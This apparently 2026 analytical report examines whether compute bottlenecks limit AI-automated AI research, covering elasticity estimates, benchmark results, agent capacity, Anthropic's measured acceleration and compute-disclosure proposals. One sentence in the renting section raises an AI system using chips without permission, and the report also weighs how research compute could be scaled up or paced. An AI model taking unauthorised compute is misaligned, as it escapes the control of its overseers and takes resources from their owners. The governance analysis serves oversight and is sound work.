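They fitted two versions. The first measures research compute in calculations. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so a company with ten times the compute and models ten times larger can run no more of these experiments than before.

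| Data used | Observations | Elasticity, compute in calculations | Elasticity, compute in frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with compute prices adjusted | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| All, with local wages used to predict relative prices | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

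The estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest elasticity this model allows. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. Over the decade, staff pay fell as a share of research spending. Calculations were getting cheaper, which suggests that companies bought so many because they replaced labour well. Frontier experiments were getting more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. In that case, companies kept paying for experiments because labour could not replace them.

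Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling because it is below 1. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 325, which is too high to matter for a long time. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1 too.

The data are weak. Headcounts include sales and office staff, and pay data for many of the years come from job advertisements and salary websites. Research compute is the worst measured. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI that year imply that other research cost about nine times as much as final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the slope if the true ratio never changed. But fixing the ratio also fixes the number of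 frontier experiments, so one of the two inputs in the second version is constant by assumption.

The sample is also very small. The main analysis uses 27 observations, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25, and observations from the same company in successive years are far from independent. Companies also learned during this decade that larger models work better, which alone would have led them to buy more compute per researcher. The first version would count this as substitution. Whitfill and Wu later helped write Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which calls these findings inconclusive.

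### Davidson's case against an early bottleneck

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons to expect progress to continue for a long time on fixed compute. It responds to Epoch AI, which had pointed to an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and capital have equal weights, that elasticity means adding labour alone can raise output at most about fivefold.

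Estimates of the elasticity from other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and Davidson considers them a poor guide. The ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold in the underlying data. As the table of ceilings shows, doubling labour has much the same effect at any elasticity, so such data are little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms redesign their production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI systems could redesign research within days or weeks. But testing a new way of doing research would itself take chip time.

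The industrial estimates also account for the number of workers but not their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that ability is an important omission.

Davidson's strongest argument is that researchers can run more experiments without more chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, which grow as models do. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that algorithms kept improving at the same pace over the previous decade,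 even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs grew faster than the stock of chips. That history supports him only if the improvement came from research and not from the growth of training runs.

Davidson also considers a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible, because an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. This is a judgment, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

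Finally, Davidson argues that AI can improve by several routes, such as better training data or better software around a model, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues explain how this could fail. Suppose a training run has two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI systems cut one process's compute use to almost nothing but couldn't improve the other, the run would still need half as much compute as before, so progress would speed up briefly and then stall. A single route is enough only if it can produce a lot of progress without improvements in the others.

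Davidson's best guess is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is between 0.83 and 1. If the two are weighted equally, a hundredfold increase in labour would then speed up research six to ten times, so compute would matter a great deal only later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

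### How much compute past discoveries needed

If important ideas have come from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips should be less of an obstacle to research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the first stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, where that paper gave enough detail.

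Many of these innovations took very little computation. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed could do in about two days. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, usually because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers can check without a long training run. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short time.

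Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have stayed within a limit on compute. About half used no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half used no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9–3.4), much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Part of the growth may reflect what researchers had available rather than what they needed.

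These figures understate the compute that discoveries take, because they leave out failed ideas, unpublished trials and most of the later work to confirm that an idea works in larger models. The list covers only openly described methods, and none from reinforcement learning or other later stages of training. Each innovation counts equally, so a compute limit that would have allowed half of them might have allowed much more or much less than half of the progress.

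### Gains that appear only at large scale

The value of an innovation can depend on how much compute a developer has. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from hundreds of published models that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In their statistical fit, however, the value of an improvement differed very little between small and large models.

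Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models to measure how much compute algorithmic improvements save. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the transformer design itself, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. With published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, the total saving was still less than a hundredfold.

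They then trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A transformer with most of its newer components removed showed no such pattern.

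Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is where the general trend among notable models stood in 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

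The savings in the first two rows depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, about a million times smaller, the total saving would be only about 20-fold.

This weakens Davidson's argument from history. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer invented nothing for several years but trained the same type of transformer with ever more compute, the transformer's efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Steady measured progress is therefore poor evidence that researchers were finding new ideas at a steady rate, or that they could have kept doing so with fixed compute.

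The transformer appears in both lines of evidence. A small experiment was enough to discover it, but most of its benefit came when developers used it at a scale thousands of times larger. An AI system might likewise find good ideas with little compute but be unable to tell which would improve a large model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable algorithms could do worse than existing ones in small tests.

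The extrapolation is very large, and it depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. Developers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out training data, reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Their advantage over Ho and colleagues' estimate is that the researchers changed one thing at a time, which is impossible with published models that differ in many ways.

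Progress could continue after compute stops growing, even if algorithmic gains depend on scale. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a new scale-dependent algorithm could improve ability more at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. A frontier developer whose fleet stopped growing would still have a very large budget to use with such an algorithm.

### TasteVal and the efficient use of experiments

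Better researchers get more from the same chips by choosing more informative experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems do this. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious requests, and kept them secret so that models could not have seen solutions.

In each run, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill could have little effect on the comparison. Each run had one H100, with up to 40 hours of chip time and up to 120 hours in total. The tested model could think without restriction within the time limit.

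Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding model and the same limits. They could not use AI to design experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard for comparison. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier on that task was 2.

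Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models tested, had an average multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Multipliers, which reflect how soon the models reach good results, had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

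In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. If that multiplier applied to frontier research, a ceiling of 2 would rise to 4.6 and a ceiling of 32 to about 74. The ceilings would keep rising as long as AI systems kept getting better at choosing experiments, so even a low elasticity would not limit progress to a fixed speed.

TasteVal also includes a small test of whether more thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens before starting another experiment, unless the current one finished first. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. The runs cost 53% more. Judging by average costs, they spent roughly $140 more to save less than $30 of chip time. The trade would look much better for a large experiment,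 where the same amount of thinking could save thousands of chip-hours.

Frontier research is harder than these tasks, which give quick and reliable scores, use a single chip and leave out the choice of which problem to study. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant. The experts had not faced the harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with them.

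A multiplier on one chip also measures time saved when experiments run one after another. A company with 100,000 chips runs many experiments at once, and TasteVal does not test how well models plan those. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the reason may be the 40-hour tasks more than the limits of AI.

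### Other tests with more chips or more thinking

Several other tests from 2026 varied the resources available to research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research projects on eight H100s after an agent had attempted them on A6000s, an older workstation chip. The papers' average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers concluded that poor experiment design was holding the agent back, not a lack of compute. They found that their automated reviewers were too generous to papers written by agents, so the scores are a rough measure.

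In *AIRA_2* (2026), extra chips helped only when the agent could use the results of one run to choose the next. When parallel runs shared no information, using several chips soon worked no better than using one.

The gains from more thinking are also limited. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent trying to improve another model gained one point on a test of school mathematics for every 3.7 million extra tokens. On a much harder mathematics test, 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agent mostly refined its first strategy instead of finding a better one.

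*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, even with the same agent and model, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs). But an agent may use more of its budget because its search is already going well, so the correlation doesn't show that a larger budget would have helped.

All these tests measure agents available in 2026 on small tasks. An agent that designs experiments badly will waste extra chips, but compute could become the main limit once its experiments are better designed.

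### An experiment that could separate the estimates

Estimating the elasticity requires varying labour and compute independently over a wide range, and none of these tests did so. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues proposed randomising both the labour and the compute that teams inside AI companies receive. This would be expensive, and they suggested using AI agents as a cheaper form of labour.

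The cheapest option they list is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could show which input matters more at present, but they could hardly show the elasticity, because managers can't guess precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up research by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 47% at 2.58. The difference would be much easier to detect with a hundred times the labour, where the predicted speed-ups are 2-fold and 35-fold. Companies can't hire that many researchers for a trial, but they can run that many more agents.

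A useful trial would therefore give teams of agents 1, 10 or 100 units of labour and, separately, 1, 10 or 100 units of compute for experiments. It would count the chips that run the agents as labour, since otherwise adding agents would use up compute meant for experiments. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve models, already lets researchers change an agent's budget while keeping the task the same. That budget covers several kinds of work, so the trial would need separate limits for thinking and for experiments.

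Whitfill and Wu's two versions also differ on whether larger models need larger experiments. An experiment could settle this by having some teams find improvements for a small model and others for a model 100 times larger, with the same labour and compute. If both groups did equally well, total compute would be the right measure. If the teams working on the larger model did much worse, the number of near-frontier experiments would matter more, and the low estimates of the elasticity would become more believable.

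Researchers could run a first version on models that take only hours to train. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this might miss the most important effects, so someone would eventually have to test the improvements on a frontier-sized model. Only a few companies have enough chips for that.

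## How much capacity an AI system could use to develop its successors

An AI system that worked on its successors inside one of those companies would have the use of only some of the company's chips. A rough estimate of how many research agents a developer could run at once multiplies four numbers:

$$N = W \times d \times r \times a$$

*N* is the number of research agents. *W* is the number of agents that all the world's AI chips could run if they did nothing else, *d* is the developer's share of those chips, and *r* is the share of the developer's compute that goes to research. The fraction of research compute that runs the agents themselves is *a*, and the rest goes to the experiments and training runs they propose. Chip counts give a fair estimate of *d* and company accounts give a less reliable one of *r*, but no developer publishes its value for *a*.

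### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models of the time. The estimate, explained in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), counts each non-stop session of a model such as the one that powers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as one agent. Epoch AI started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. It then worked out how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, that memory would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run.

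An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. The agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Hours are a poor measure of output, because agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

The number of agents varies more with the choice of model than it does within that range. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computing per agent. That is 11 times the top of the range for the best models. A developer would probably use its best model to choose experiments and a less demanding one for routine programming, so it could run well over the number of agents estimated from the best model alone. An earlier essay, *Counting AGIs*, considered possibilities ranging from a small number of human-level AI systems to hundreds of millions,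 depending on how much computing each one needed.

Li and Bye also note that data-centre construction could delay the use of shipped chips, so the full number of agents might not be possible until some time in 2028.

Estimating how many H100e each agent uses makes it easier to compare agents with experiments. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027, of which about 128 million would date from 2025 or later. That works out to 0.75 to 4 H100e per agent. This estimate is only good enough for rough comparisons, because it combines a memory forecast with a sales trend that may not match it.

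### One developer's agents

Take a developer that has 15% of the world's stock and gives 20% of its capacity to internal agents. If half of its capacity goes to research, the agents use 40% of research compute:

$$0.15 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.03$$

Three percent of 33 million to 171 million is about 1 million to 5 million agents.

A 15% share is plausible for the largest developer. Epoch AI put OpenAI at 10–15% of running capacity at the end of 2025, and reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts of Blackwell chips would be about 14.5 million H100e, which is 11% of the 135 million sold, or about 14% of those running if installation takes three months. Newer chips would raise OpenAI's figure somewhat.

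The 20% for agents is an assumption with much less evidence to support it. The best clue is that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. If agents started out using 1% of a developer's capacity, and their use doubled every month while the capacity quadrupled every year, they would pass 20% after a little over five months and use all of the capacity after eight. Growth that fast must end soon, but the agents' share could reach 20% first.

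| Developer's share of world stock | Share of its capacity for agents | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.2–0.9 million |
| 15% | 6% | 0.3–1.5 million |
| 15% | 20% | 1.0–5.1 million |
| 15% | 50% | 2.5–12.8 million |
| 30% | 50% | 5.0–25.7 million |

In the 15% and 20% case, serving uses 50% of the developer's capacity and agents use 20%, which leaves 30% for experiments and training. That 30% is about 6 million H100e, or between 1 and 6 per agent. The typical academic in Khandelwal's survey could use four GPUs, so each agent would have roughly as many chips as a PhD student had in 2024, but the agent's chips would be much faster.

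Agents that needed experiments near the size of the largest training runs would face a long queue. Six million H100e could support about 97 runs the size of GPT-4.5 at a time, using the middle estimate of 63,000 chips for each, while more than a million agents would have ideas to test. Smaller runs would make the queue much shorter. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100e could support dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-scale runs, so 6 million might support a few hundred.

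The queue would also get longer if the split stayed the same. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the number of agents per H100e used for experiments would rise by more than three-quarters every year. To keep the two in balance, a developer would have to move chips from agents to experiments.

Large numbers of agents also can't work entirely in parallel. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which concludes that limits on parallel work could delay extremely fast progress even after automated research produces millions of virtual researchers. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Extra agents can shorten the other nine-tenths to almost nothing, but the project will still take a tenth of the original time unless those steps also become faster.

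### The limit on reallocation

A developer could get more research compute by cutting off its customers. If research already has a share r of the capacity in use, moving all serving capacity to research multiplies research compute by

$$\frac{1}{r}$$

A developer that moved all its serving capacity to research would double its research capacity if research already used half of the total. The increase would be a factor of 1.5 if research used two-thirds, and only 1.35 if it used 74%, as at OpenAI in 2024. A developer can do this only once, because afterwards it has no serving capacity left to move.

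Ordinary growth soon produces a gain of the same size. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months. The world's AI computing capacity doubled about every seven months on average from 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, but it has doubled more slowly recently. A fast-growing developer that shut out every customer would therefore get the extra research compute about half a year sooner than it would through ordinary growth.

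The number of agents can rise by a factor of more than 1/r, because agents use only part of research compute. In the example above, giving all serving capacity to agents would raise their share of compute from 20% to 70% without changing the compute for experiments. The number of agents would rise 3.5-fold, to between 3.5 million and 18 million.

How much faster research would go depends on how well the extra agents could make up for the missing experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

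$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

L is research labour and K is compute for experiments, as before, and the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1, a value that other researchers dispute. If agents do all the labour, it gives these results for the example:

| Where the serving half goes | Agents | Experiments | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to agents | 3.5× | 1× | 2.0× |
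| All to experiments | 1× | 2.7× | 1.6× |
| In proportion to present use | 2× | 2× | 2.0× |
| Best split under the formula | 2.75× | 1.5× | 2.1× |

Even the best split gains little over doubling everything. Giving everything to agents does worse if labour replaces compute less easily. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, the first row falls from 2.0 to about 1.6.

A real developer would also struggle to move all of its serving capacity. It may not control the chips that a cloud company uses to sell the developer's models, and some customers have paid for service in advance.

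### Who would pay for the next chips

Customers pay for much of the growth that makes reallocation look small by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and its compute cost $9.86 billion. Without customers, Anthropic would owe nearly as much for compute but have no sales revenue to cover it.

Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Anthropic had no other costs, the $131 billion would pay for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. But its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and if that growth continued, the cash would last between four and five quarters.

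Cutting off customers is also an expensive way to get chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most about 18 cents on serving compute for each dollar of revenue, if the estimated division of its compute bill is right. Moving a dollar's worth of chips from the average customer to research would therefore lose at least $5.50 of sales, while renting the same amount of extra capacity would cost $2 even at twice the usual price. A developer that cares about money should rent every chip it can find before it turns away an average customer. Free users and heavy users on cheap subscriptions bring in much less per chip, so a developer short of capacity would presumably limit them first.

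Investors might replace the lost revenue, as they have paid for research before. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, and it still raised very large sums afterwards. An investor who believed that a year of concentrated research would produce a system worth trillions of dollars would have good reason to cover a year of lost sales.

The amounts are now much larger, though. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, nearly half of all the money it has ever raised. Fast-growing sales also help persuade investors, and customers who leave for a competitor help pay for that competitor's chips. Investors could probably support a developer through several months without customers, but it seems doubtful that they would do so for several years unless the research produced results impressive enough to persuade them without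 sales.

The choice between serving customers and doing research would be easier if there were too few customers for the chips. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the projected compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' combined revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Earning that much at current prices would take 4–8% of the compute. Lower prices would attract more use, but Li and Bye think there could still be a glut of agents. Developers could then use the chip-hours they had reserved but couldn't sell to run research agents.

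### What "AI 2027" expected

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", describes a company whose AI systems take over AI research. In the accompanying *Compute Forecast*, the leading company shifts its compute use towards automating research and also expands data generation. By the end of 2027, it uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second.

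The number of copies forecast in "AI 2027" is close to what Epoch AI's later estimate implies. A developer with 15% of the world's stock could run 300,000 to 1.5 million agents on 6% of its capacity. But Epoch AI's figure of about ten seconds for a thousand-word answer, or 100 words a second, is only a fifth of the speed forecast in "AI 2027". The extra speed comes from specialised inference chips and large improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which the company would have to achieve by the end of 2027.

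The forecast also shows that 6% of compute could be enough for a very large research staff. OpenAI's research share fell by more than that between 2024 and 2025, from 74% to about half. That fall runs against the expected shift towards research, at least at OpenAI and in the early part of the forecast. The faster growth of agents within research fits the forecast better, but outsiders cannot check the 6% figure until the agents' share of compute is published.

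In an early scoring of other parts of the scenario, the forecasters put the speed-up of AI research at 17% of the predicted level and developers' revenue at 80%, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. Revenue later passed the prediction, which would help explain why customers took a larger share of OpenAI's chips.

### Evidence of faster research at Anthropic

By November 2026, the forecasters thought research was ahead of their scenario, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team reviewed internal results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys over 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks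 about twice as fast as before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Performance may also improve faster on tasks with clear answers than on messier real work. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the most important part of the analysis. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

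Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that Anthropic is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. This figure follows if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. An increase of 1.4 times, instead of a doubling, would give only 1.3. They estimate that a speed-up of 1.7 is about five months ahead of "AI 2027".

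They also stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, if compute for experiments stayed fixed, labour would have to become 2.6 times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They used several methods:

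| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
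| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These forecasts agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimate, so an error in either would move several dates at once. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the few runs that predicted this speed-up is a reasonable quick fix, but they may have predicted it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

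The update was also a sudden change of view. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Much of the change since then came from a single report based on one developer, and most of the best evidence for it is secret.

The simple extrapolations do not separately model how compute is divided. They extend recent trends, which amounts to assuming that the supply of chips for agents and experiments will keep growing about as fast as it has been.

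Tadepalli argues that more of the acceleration should be attributed to compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, because ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles research compute to match, progress doubles under Greenblatt's formula, whereas AI alone would have raised it by only 46%. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra research compute is included.

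Tadepalli argues from incentives and did not measure how much research compute Anthropic added. Anthropic's total compute spending grew nearly fivefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, which is easily enough to allow for the effect, but some of that money went to serving models and to expensive short-term rentals. If Tadepalli is right, agents need a growing supply of chips for experiments to keep up the present pace, so the limit on reallocation would seriously constrain a developer that can't buy more.

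According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of its business plan in its prospectus, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Neither statement is strong evidence that the plan will work, because a company selling shares has reason both to make its technology sound powerful and to list every risk.

The November amendment gives a more specific warning, that Anthropic may soon reach its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must see or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works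 at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Tadepalli's argument bears directly on the second part.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require each generation of AI to speed up research enough to make up for whatever became scarce, including chips for experiments.

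### Renting chips on the open market

All these figures are for an AI system whose developer has authorised the work. Such a system runs on chips the developer has already paid for, close to the fast networks that large training runs need, and it can use the developer's unreleased models. A start-up or university that uses an AI system for this work has to pay for each chip-hour.

SpaceX's 2026 rentals to Anthropic and Google, at about $3.06 and $4.60 per H100e-hour, are the best recent guides to the price of computing capacity. Small customers probably pay more. The table shows how much capacity different monthly budgets would rent at those prices, and how many frontier-model agents the chips could run if they did nothing else.

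| Monthly budget | H100e | Agents at once, with no experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 30–45 | 8–60 |
| $1 million | 300–450 | 75–600 |
| $100 million | 30,000–45,000 | 7,500–60,000 |
| $1 billion | 300,000–450,000 | 75,000–600,000 |

The example developer's 1 million to 5 million agents would occupy about 4 million H100e. Renting that much capacity would cost roughly $110 billion to $160 billion a year at 2026 prices, not counting the compute for experiments. Anthropic's total compute spending in the third quarter was at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Prices may be lower by the end of 2027, but the chips would still be hard to get, since 4 million H100e is about as much as chip makers sold in the last three months of 2025.

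An outside system would also need a model to run, and the strongest models are mostly available only through their developers' paid services, whose prices include the developer's profit as well as the cost of the chips. If Anthropic's serving costs are at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, its customers pay on average more than five times what the chips cost, a markup Anthropic avoids when it runs its own research agents.

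Models that anyone can download avoid it, and some are cheap to run, but they are less capable than the best closed models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the top downloadable model matched the cyber skills the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. The gap in research skill could be larger or smaller. An outsider could make up for some of it by running more agents, since the world's chips could run at least 11 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models.

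An AI system might also use chips without permission. The capacity it gained would depend on how many chips it could reach and how soon the owner noticed.

Renting's one advantage for modest projects is that a customer can use a few chips for a short time. A trial like those in TasteVal, with one H100 for 40 hours, would cost about $120 to $180 in chip time at these prices, plus the cost of running the agent. Many outsiders could afford hundreds of such trials. A training run the size of GPT-4.5's, at about 184 million H100-hours, would cost between $560 million and $850 million.

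## Proposals to disclose and limit the share used for AI research

The share of computing capacity that a developer uses for AI research largely determines how many agents and experiments it can run for its next model. No frontier developer regularly publishes this share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on November 17 through the AI Futures Project, proposes that developers disclose the share, let an outsider check it, and then reduce it. Pacing here means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI.

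### How a disclosure would work

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the log would also identify the code and data, any agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents it started. An auditor could then trace an experiment back to the agent that launched it. For a customer's request, the company would record the model, the number of tokens and whether it later trained on the exchange.

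Next, the company would convert all chip-hours to one unit, such as H100e-hours, and sort the jobs using both AI classifiers and human reviewers. Capabilities research would include experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training more capable models, and running agents that help with any of these. The company would also estimate how much capacity sat idle.

It would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that class really went to capabilities research, the chance of at least one such project in a sample of 30 would be

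$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) writes that the auditor must confirm both that the jobs in the log match the published shares and that the company has no compute outside the log.

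### From 66% to 20%

The proposal includes an invented company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other serving | 19% | 51% |
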